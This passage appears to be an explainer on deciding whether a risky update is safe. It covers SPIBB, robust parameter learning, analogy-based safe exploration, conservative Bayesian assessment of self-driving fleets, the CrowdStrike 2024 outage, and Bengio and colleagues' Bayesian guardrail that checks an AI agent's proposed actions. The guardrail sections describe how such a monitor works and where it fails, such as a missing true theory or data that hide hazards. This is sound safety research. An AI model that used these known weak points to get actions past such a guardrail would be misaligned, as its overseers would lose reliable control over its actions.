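Engelen and colleagues tested the method on five problems, with 1,024 repetitions each. In a grid world and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, it needed less than a hundredth of the data that plain SPIBB did. In Pac-Man it made no difference, because no two transitions in that model share a parameter.

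A second technique did help in Pac-Man. It uses only the transition graph, and removes any action whose best possible result is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently. Where it found actions to remove, it also cut the data needed by a factor of about a hundred. It would not decide whether to update machine 7, because the best possible result of updating is better than the result of keeping the old software.

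Tying has a drawback, which appeared in three of the five problems. In some runs the new policy did worse than the baseline, and the drops were larger for parametric SPIBB than for plain SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues explain that one wrong estimate now affects many state-action pairs at once. They also state that parametric SPIBB is guaranteed to do at least as well as SPIBB, but given these results, that can't be true of every set of records. Parametric SPIBB does keep SPIBB's limit on how far the new policy may fall below the baseline.

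That limit was loose. With a threshold of 200 records, it allowed a loss of about 41 points in rock-paper-scissors, but two policies can differ by at most 40 points if each round is worth one point either way. Raising the threshold to 1,000 lowered the allowed loss to 19 points and made the drops smaller. Parametric SPIBB still needed far less data than plain SPIBB.

### Relations short of equality

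Components that are not identical may still be related in a known way. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable channels. A command arrives with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position and are known, while the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere. The probability may differ at every position, so tying alone may not pool any data.

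The method first uses the data to compute a confidence interval for each distinct expression. Each interval limits the possible values of θ₁ and θ₂, and the method keeps only the pairs that satisfy every limit.

This can bound the risk of an action nobody has tried. Suppose the update can install by a fast route, which breaks a machine with probability f, or a slow route, which breaks it with probability s. Type A machines take the fast route 80% of the time, type B 20%, and type C, on which nobody has tried the update, 50%. Trials show that the risk is at most 0.01 for type A and 0.02 for type B. The risk for type C is 0.5f + 0.5s, which is the average of the other two, so it is at most 0.015. With tying alone, the worst-case risk for type C would still be 1.

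Schnitzer and colleagues compared the method with tying alone on the same 100,000 simulated runs per problem. The table shows the range that each approach could guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, for the best policy's result in the largest version of each of four problems.

| Problem | Measure | Tying alone | With all known relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | chance of success | 0 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
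| Aircraft | chance of success | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Betting game | expected reward | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Glider | expected reward | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 |

On the Mars problem, a worst-case planner that used only tying, the assumption that components are identical, could not rule out failing every time. When it also used the relations, it could guarantee success at least 60% of the time from the same data.

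The gain requires some extra computation. The exact set of possible probabilities isn't rectangular, because the same θ₁ appears in many states, and planning against it is NP-hard. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore turn the result back into a separate interval for each expression, which makes the set slightly too large but keeps the guarantee. This took about 6% more time than tying alone on the Mars problem. On a betting problem with 185,000 distinct expressions, the method did not finish within two hours.

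The method can also reveal a false assumption. If the assumed relations are right, some parameter values should satisfy all the intervals. When none do, Schnitzer and colleagues treat this as statistical evidence against the model and fall back on the separate intervals. At 99.9% confidence, this test wrongly counts against a correct model at most once in 1,000 data sets.

But the check can't detect when the model wrongly treats two machines as identical, which is the mistake that matters most to the operator. If the model labels machines 7 and 8 with the same p, the method pools their records before it computes any interval, so any difference between them is averaged out. To detect the difference, the operator would have to compute a separate interval for each machine before pooling. Even this can't reveal a difference if nobody has updated one of the machines, because that machine's interval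 runs from 0 to 1 and is compatible with any probability.

### Practising on a safe copy

A tightrope walker would practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) builds an algorithm on this idea, called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). ASE needs no simulator and allows random outcomes with unknown probabilities.

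The agent starts in a safe set where it can move around freely, and it knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It also has an analogy function and an allowed difference, Δ. The analogy function matches similar outcomes, such as moving one step forward on the practice rope and moving one step forward on the real one. Δ limits the sum of the differences between the probabilities of matching outcomes. For two identical ropes, Δ is zero. For two machines whose breakage probabilities differ by 0.002, Δ is 0.004, because their probabilities of success also differ by 0.002.

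ASE extends the safe set as follows:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities of the actions it has tried, each with a margin of error.
2. For an untried action, it borrows the estimate of an analogous action and adds Δ to the margin of error. If several estimates are available, it uses the most precise.
3. It waits until this margin is less than half of τ, a known minimum transition probability like p_min. The agent can then rule out every outcome that has never occurred and list everything the action might do.
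4. It adds the action to the safe set if the agent can get there, can get back, and can't land anywhere outside the set.

The agent plans the route to the goal that looks best under optimistic estimates, finds the actions on that route that it can't yet show are safe, and practises only their analogues. If practice shows that the route is unsafe, it plans another.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They also bound the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy, and this bound grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

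The second result also assumes that whenever a safe action lies just outside the current safe set, there is a path back from it on which every step resembles an action already in the set, with Δ at most τ/4. The walker must be able to practise turning round and coming back as well as crossing. If this assumption fails, the agent stays safe but may never expand its safe set far enough to find the best policy.

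The experiments used two simulated worlds: a grid of five islands that the agent jumps between, and a platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces. In the platform game, the same action on the same type of surface counted as analogous at any horizontal position. Roderick and colleagues also gave the analogies to the unsafe algorithms, which would otherwise have taken too long.

| Algorithm | Unsafe states entered, islands | Unsafe states entered, platform game |
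|---|---|---|
| MBIE, which explores towards the goal | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| Mostly greedy, with random actions | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe versions | 0 | 0 |

ASE also made far fewer poor choices before settling on a good policy than safe versions of R-MAX and the greedy algorithm did. Roderick and colleagues could supply the analogies themselves because they designed both worlds, but an operator has to get them from another source.

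The operator can test the update on a spare machine, which serves the same purpose as the practice rope. ASE adds an action to the safe set only if it has no chance of leading to a trap, so even a low risk is too much. A single breakage on the spare therefore rules out the update for all 20 machines.

ASE also needs a great many trials. If τ is 0.01, its formula for the margin of error requires about 383,000 installations on the spare, at 95% confidence and counting only the three conditions of one machine. The Clopper–Pearson interval needs 368 to reach the same conclusion. If the spare may differ from machine 7 by the largest Δ that the return-path assumption allows, ASE's requirement quadruples to about 1.5 million. These numbers are so large mostly because ASE's formula, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is loose. The idea of borrowing evidence from an analogous action would also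 work with a tighter formula.

### Self-driving fleets after a software update

A company whose cars all run the same software can add up their miles as if a single car had driven them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) models this with the same independent chance of a fatal accident in every mile. The researchers ask how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013.

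The standard calculation gives 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues instead start from what an assessor already believes and use the least favourable probabilities consistent with those beliefs. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

Suppose the fleet completes its 69 million miles and the company then installs a new version of the software. How many more miles the fleet needs depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

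| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor has even a 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than a quarter of the original testing. At 80% confidence, it needs more miles than the old version did from scratch. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and explain that the old version benefited from the assessor's direct confidence in its design. The calculation for the new version instead uses the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

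Beyond a certain point, each extra mile on the old version increases the number of miles needed on the new one. A very long clean record suggests that the old version is exceptionally safe, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the new version is too.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, complain that assessors usually either reuse old evidence in full or discard it all. They study a milder change, where a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with its software unchanged. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. The assessor also has some direct confidence in the car's safety in each season.

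In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, so each counts as roughly an eighth of a direct summer trial. After 200 summer situations without a failure, 1,000 winter ones raise confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds little because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

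### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its monitoring software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file crashed millions of devices. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the file was available for 78 minutes and affected computers that were online during that time and had version 7.11 or later of the software. Mac and Linux computers were not affected.

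CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the monitoring software. One part required 21 inputs for a new type of threat detection, but another part supplied only 20. When the new file called for a check of the 21st input, the software read past the end of the list and the computer crashed.

Every computer with the affected software shared this flaw and crashed the next time Windows passed the software a certain common type of message. Testing on a handful of computers would very probably have exposed the flaw within minutes. But CrowdStrike released files of this kind to all customers at once, although it released new versions of the monitoring software itself in stages, first internally and then to early adopters. Delaying the files also carried a risk, because they were meant to protect quickly against new attacks.

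Earlier successes made the flaw harder to see. CrowdStrike had released four files for the same type of detection in March and April, and all had worked. Those files and the company's 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard for the 21st input, which accepts any value, so the software never had to read that input. The mistake was to treat the new file as identical to the earlier ones. CrowdStrike could correctly have treated the computers as identical, which would have made a small first stage of the release very informative.

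The same distinction applies to the 20 machines. Trying this update on machine 8 may provide excellent evidence of how it will affect machine 7, even if ten years of successful earlier updates to machine 7 do not.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing each new file in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, and it waits after each stage to collect data. The July damage was mostly reversible, but it would have been permanent if the update had destroyed the computers. Although the first repairs had to be done by hand, about 99% of the affected type of installation was back online ten days later.

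### What would justify calling machines identical?

The operator has to justify the assumption that all the machines have the same p mainly from knowledge of how the update works and what could make it fail. Testing the assumption for machine 7 by trials alone would mean trying the update on that machine many times, which pooling was meant to avoid.

To assume that machines share a flaw, the operator needs to know that they match in everything the update touches, such as the hardware, the software version and the settings. To assume that they share a probability, the operator also needs to know that they face the same conditions, such as power supply and workload. Such a match can be narrow. In Salako and Muhammad's example of a self-driving car's safety monitor, the pooled records all come from one software version, in daytime, on dry city streets, at junctions with traffic lights and at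 10 to 15 metres per second. Records from the next speed band go into a separate group.

Regulators accept several arguments of this kind. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list "substantial equivalence" for products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, "globally at least equivalent" in transport, and "proven in use" in standards for industrial and automotive electronics. But they point out that none of these rules specifies how much weight to give the old evidence once new evidence arrives.

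Past updates can provide evidence that machines share flaws. If 100 earlier updates each either worked on all 20 machines or failed on all 20, the chance that the next one works on some machines and fails on others is below 3%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, which CrowdStrike wrongly assumed.

An operator who can't defend the assumption that the machines are identical may be able to defend the weaker assumption that they are random draws from one population. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) make this assumption in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. Their example is a drone that flies on several days with different winds. The method learns a policy from some of the days, tests it on others, and puts an upper bound on the chance that the policy falls short on a new day, without learning how the winds are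 distributed.

Similarly, if 299 machines drawn at random from a large fleet each survive one installation, we can be 95% confident that the next machine drawn at random has less than a 1% chance of breaking. This holds however much the machines differ, but it doesn't apply to a particular machine. If one machine in 200 is certain to fail, machine 7 could be one of those.

Any doubt about whether the machines are identical counts against the risk budget. Suppose 299 clean trials on a spare show that its p is below 0.01, and the operator is 97% sure that machine 7 is identical to it. If machine 7 is different, in the worst case it is certain to break. The risk of updating it is then at most 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 0.04, which is within a budget of 0.05. If the operator is only 95% sure, the risk can reach 0.06, and more trials on the spare cannot bring it below 0.05.

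## What is gained and lost by giving up the worst case?

An operator who treats a 3% doubt as a 3% risk has already given up the strict worst-case assumption. A strict planner would set p_7 to 1 if machine 7 could differ from the spare at all. The operator can go further and weight every possible value of p by how likely it seems.

### The average risk of an update

A prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of p before any trial. The chance of a breakage in a single installation is the average of p under the operator's current belief. If n trials on an identical spare succeed, the operator multiplies the weight of each value by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n successes if that value is right, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. High values of p lose weight fastest, so the average falls.

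The table compares three priors with the 95% upper bound that a worst-case planner would use.

| Belief before any trial | Risk with no data | Risk after 20 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values of p equally likely | 0.5 | 0.045 | 18 |
| 50% sure that p is 0, otherwise all values equally likely | 0.25 | 0.002 | 3 |
| 90% sure that p is 0, otherwise all values equally likely | 0.05 | 0.0002 | none |
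| No prior, worst case | 1 | 0.14 | 59 |

An operator with the third prior can update machine 7 immediately, which worst-case planning rules out. But after the same 20 trials, the risk calculated from the first prior is about 190 times as high as the risk calculated from the third.

For several installations, the operator has to average the risk of the whole plan, because Moldovan and Abbeel showed that averaging the failure probability p first can mislead. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that breaks all 20 machines, the risk for the whole plan is 1%. Averaging p first would treat this as 20 independent risks of 0.01 and give 18%.

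Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) warn in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that standard Bayesian estimates are too optimistic about catastrophic failures. Engineers normally redesign the robot after such a failure, which makes the old records obsolete, so the records of the current design never contain one. The choice of prior would hardly matter if there were many recorded failures, but it can determine the estimate when there are none.

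### The most pessimistic prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs they can defend instead of a full prior. They then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose the operator states only that p is exactly zero with probability θ. After n clean trials, the worst prior puts all the remaining weight on a single value q, and the average risk is

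(1 − θ)·q·(1 − q)^n / (θ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q)^n).

The worst q is close to 1/(n + 1), because the spare would probably have broken already if q were much higher, and a much lower q does little harm.

With θ = 0.9, the risk is 0.1 before any trial, 0.026 after one clean trial and 0.0019 after 20. The last figure is about eight times that in the third row of the table, where the operator spread the remaining 10% evenly. With a budget of 0.05, one clean trial on a spare is enough to permit the update. An operator without a spare would have to be 95% sure that the update is harmless.

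Zhao and colleagues tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that finds and turns valves. They assumed 90% confidence that low visibility could never lead to a catastrophic failure. After 49 missions, the method estimated the probability of such a failure in low visibility at 0.000032 per step. The true value in the simulation was 0.00001, so the estimate was about three times the true risk, which is safer than an underestimate.

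A single breakage proves that p is not zero. The worst prior can then put all the remaining probability on values close to 1, so the ban returns no matter how many trials succeeded. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that an assessor can avoid this only by stating more beliefs, including some confidence that the software is very reliable but imperfect.

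One example is a claim that software will handle its next 46 requests without a failure, with a probability of about 99%. If all values of p, the probability that a request fails, are equally likely at first, supporting the claim takes 4,602 requests without a failure. The conservative version uses only three facts about that prior: how much weight it gives to p below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. It needs 46,861 requests without a failure. If one request fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. If the second boundary were one in 1,000 instead, no number of successes after a failure would be enough to support the claim in the conservative version.

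Salako and Muhammad stress that this kind of conservatism is relative, because the most pessimistic prior changes with the claim and the data. An assessor therefore can't use one cautious prior for everything. The calculation also assumes that requests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite results showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

With either kind of prior, the guarantee now depends on the operator's beliefs. A defender of the worst case would object that θ is an opinion. If operators say they are 95% sure an update is harmless, but only 80% of such updates are, up to one in five will break a machine, which is four times the 5% budget.

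Zhao and colleagues reply that evidence can support such a belief, for example if it shows that the developers followed a strict safety standard. Salako and Muhammad add that it is often infeasible to show extremely high reliability by testing, though they concede that the stated beliefs then strongly influence the result. A track record would help, because if 59 comparable past updates were all harmless, the operator could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such updates are harmless. But it can be hard to judge which updates are comparable, as CrowdStrike's experience shows.

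### The worst case among plausible theories

A second approach keeps the worst-case calculation but leaves out models that are implausible given the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) designs a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each with a prior weight. Each theory gives a probability for the data so far and a probability that the proposed action causes harm. A theory's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave the data, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1.

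Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Acting on the most alarming forecast is safe but may be far too cautious, so the guardrail also depends on how plausible each theory is.

The first result assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). With enough data, the true theory then has more posterior weight than any other. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. If it picks a false theory, that theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because it has less posterior weight. The guardrail's prediction is therefore at least as high as the true risk, whichever theory it picks. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

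An agent's data are usually not i.i.d., because what it has seen affects what it does next. The second result covers this case. Bad luck can lower the true theory's weight, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its prior value. This is because one divided by the weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

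The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by posterior weight. It shortlists a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the shortlist. The highest risk predicted by any theory on the shortlist is then at least the true risk.

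For example, suppose the operator's theories are that p is 0, 0.1 or 1, with prior weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. For a 95% guarantee that covers all three, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The table uses 0.0004.

| Clean trials on a spare | Values of p on the shortlist | Highest predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 52 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 53 or more | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.05, the guardrail bans the update until the 53rd clean trial and then allows it on all 20 machines. This operator's shortlist can bring the risk to zero because it has no theory between 0 and 0.1, whereas intervals based on counts never do.

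### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated "bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold makes the bandit explode and ends the game, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The average rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which gives 1,024 equally likely theories. They ran 10,000 games per setting, each lasting at most 25 steps.

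Guardrails based on the two theorems were compared with one that uses the average risk over all theories and one that uses the true theory. Each guardrail blocks an action if the risk it calculates for that action is above a limit C.

- **True theory:** There were almost no explosions when C was low. With C at 0.1 there were many, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to 93%.
- **Average risk:** There were no explosions at low C and frequent ones at higher C. It generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
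- **Shortlist with α near 1:** It rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent.
- **Shortlist with α near 0:** It blocked almost all actions, even at higher C, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- **First theorem:** It was about as cautious as the shortlist with a low α, although the data were not i.i.d. as the theorem requires.

Bengio and colleagues don't separately report how often the guardrails refused safe actions, so the drawback of caution shows up only as lost reward. That loss is likely to be large wherever the theorem applies. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, which is close to the extreme at which the guardrail blocked almost everything.

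With a high α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true risk of 0.5, where errors matter most. It still overestimated the risk of many actions, but those were mostly the less dangerous ones.

### When the true theory is not on the list

Both theorems require the true theory to have some prior weight. Suppose p is really 0.01, which is not among the operator's three theories. There is a 59% chance that 53 trials on the spare all succeed, after which the guardrail puts the risk at zero. Updating all 20 machines would then have an 18% chance of breaking at least one.

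The forum essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mainly objects that the guarantee doesn't hold if the true theory is missing from the list. It argues that checking whether the list contains an adequate theory of the world amounts to solving the original safety problem again.

The results in Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* assume a sufficiently broad prior. Bengio also argues that more computing power brings the estimated weights closer to the exact ones without requiring unlimited data, so this kind of guardrail could improve as AI systems grow. More computing power reduces errors in the calculation, but it can't give weight to a theory that the prior excludes.

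A broader prior also makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose the operator instead uses 1,000 equally likely theories, with p at 0, 0.001, 0.002, up to 0.999. Each has a prior weight of 0.001, so a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.00005. The guardrail then needs about 940 clean trials to remove every value of 0.01 or more from the shortlist, compared with 299 for the simple 95% upper bound. It no longer saves trials, but its guarantee is stronger because it holds at all times at once.

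Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor's example could reduce it.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), changes what the guarantee covers. Its guardrail uses an AI predictor trained to approximate the average over theories, and withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm are too much higher from answering than from staying silent. The safety theorem measures danger by the exact average, given the available data, rather than by the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data are good enough to reveal the hazards. If the operator's records contain no sign of a faulty power supply, a guardrail could meet this standard and still approve an update that breaks machine 7.

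### Theories that come with safe actions

Vanessa Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" also starts from a list of hypotheses, but each one comes with a set of actions that are safe if it is true. For every state, the set must include at least one action that is best in the long run. At first the agent chooses at random among actions that are safe under every hypothesis. As it learns what these actions do, it drops the hypotheses that the data contradict. It can then take any action that is safe under all the remaining hypotheses.

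For example, suppose machine 7 has a self-test. Under one hypothesis, the update is safe and the self-test passes 90% of the time. Under the other, the update breaks the machine and the self-test passes 50% of the time. The self-test is harmless under both hypotheses, so the agent repeats it until it can tell which is true, and installs the update only if the update is safe. If the self-test passed equally often under both, the agent would keep the old software forever.

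A computer can efficiently check whether the method will find enough safe actions for a given list, but for exploration in general, even deciding whether an agent can learn to act well is NP-hard. Kosoy's guiding principle is to be optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved only with a large loss.

The guarantee holds only if the list includes the true hypothesis with a correct set of safe actions. The method still assumes the worst case within the list, so a single far-fetched hypothesis can block the update. Kosoy suggests looking for the most probable group of hypotheses for which the method works and ignoring the rest. The agent may then fall into a trap that one of the ignored hypotheses predicted. Kosoy accepts this risk but wants an agent that discovers such a mistake to avoid further traps.

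### Accepting some damage while learning

The third approach lets the agent cause a limited amount of damage. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that finding out which actions are safe is easier than finding the best one, because each action is either safe or unsafe.

Suppose the operator has 20 rival versions of the update and tests them on cheap, replaceable machines. Version i breaks a test machine with probability μ_i. If the operator tolerates no risk, the algorithm discards a version the first time it breaks a machine and keeps testing the rest. It never discards a version with μ_i = 0. Any other version lasts 1/μ_i tests on average.

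Castellano and colleagues define exposure as the number of tests of unsafe versions, whether or not the tests do damage. On average, exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ_i over the unsafe versions, where μ_i is the chance that a test of version i does damage. If three versions are unsafe, with μ_i of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, average exposure is at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 tests, and the operator has lost exactly three machines by the time the algorithm has found all three versions. If the operator chooses versions at random, finding all three takes at most about 2,700 tests on average. But the operator can't tell when the search is over without knowing a minimum for the unsafe μ_i, a requirement much like knowing p_min.

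If the operator accepts a small risk, one breakage is no longer enough evidence to discard a version. The algorithm then compares how well two breakage rates explain the record, the limit μ and a lower rate μ − ε. It discards a version when the record is at least 1/c times as likely under μ. A version with a true rate of μ − ε or less has at most a chance c of being discarded by mistake. For each unsafe version, the paper's formula limits average exposure to

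1 + ln(1/c) / [μ·ln(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ)·ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε))].

The table applies this formula with μ = 0.1.

| Chance c of discarding a safe version | Gap ε | Tests of each unsafe version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 79 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 146 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 224 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | about 1,180 |

The operator can therefore reduce exposure by discarding more safe versions or by widening the gap, where the test may be inconclusive. A simulation with 1,000 actions showed the same trade-off.

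The damage can still be considerable. A version just above the 10% limit would break about 15 machines in 146 tests.

Castellano and colleagues extend the zero-risk method to MDPs, where damage may appear several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. The algorithm marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is unsafe. It finds all unsafe actions after a finite number of samples on average. That average grows with the delay before damage appears and the number of states and actions, and is inversely proportional to the smallest transition probability. The proof assumes the agent can sample any action in any state, as in a simulator.

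They also simulated a robot that has to drive around an obstacle. With the unsafe actions already marked, the robot reached the goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. A standard learner reached it in 49 of 100 after 50,000 training episodes. But marking the unsafe actions had taken two million earlier episodes, each of which ended if the robot crashed.

This guarantee requires that the algorithm can observe the damage and continue afterwards. Defenders of the worst case can object that a limit on average damage is no use if the algorithm can't recover from the first accident. If the operator treats each of the 20 machines as a separate action, the algorithm learns that machine 7 is unsafe by breaking it. Castellano and colleagues accept that an agent without a model can't avoid unsafe events while it learns, but they argue against worst-case methods because these tend to perform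 poorly when uncertainty is large. Their argument is a good reason to sacrifice a few test machines to find the faulty versions of an update, but not to experiment on a server that all 20 machines share.
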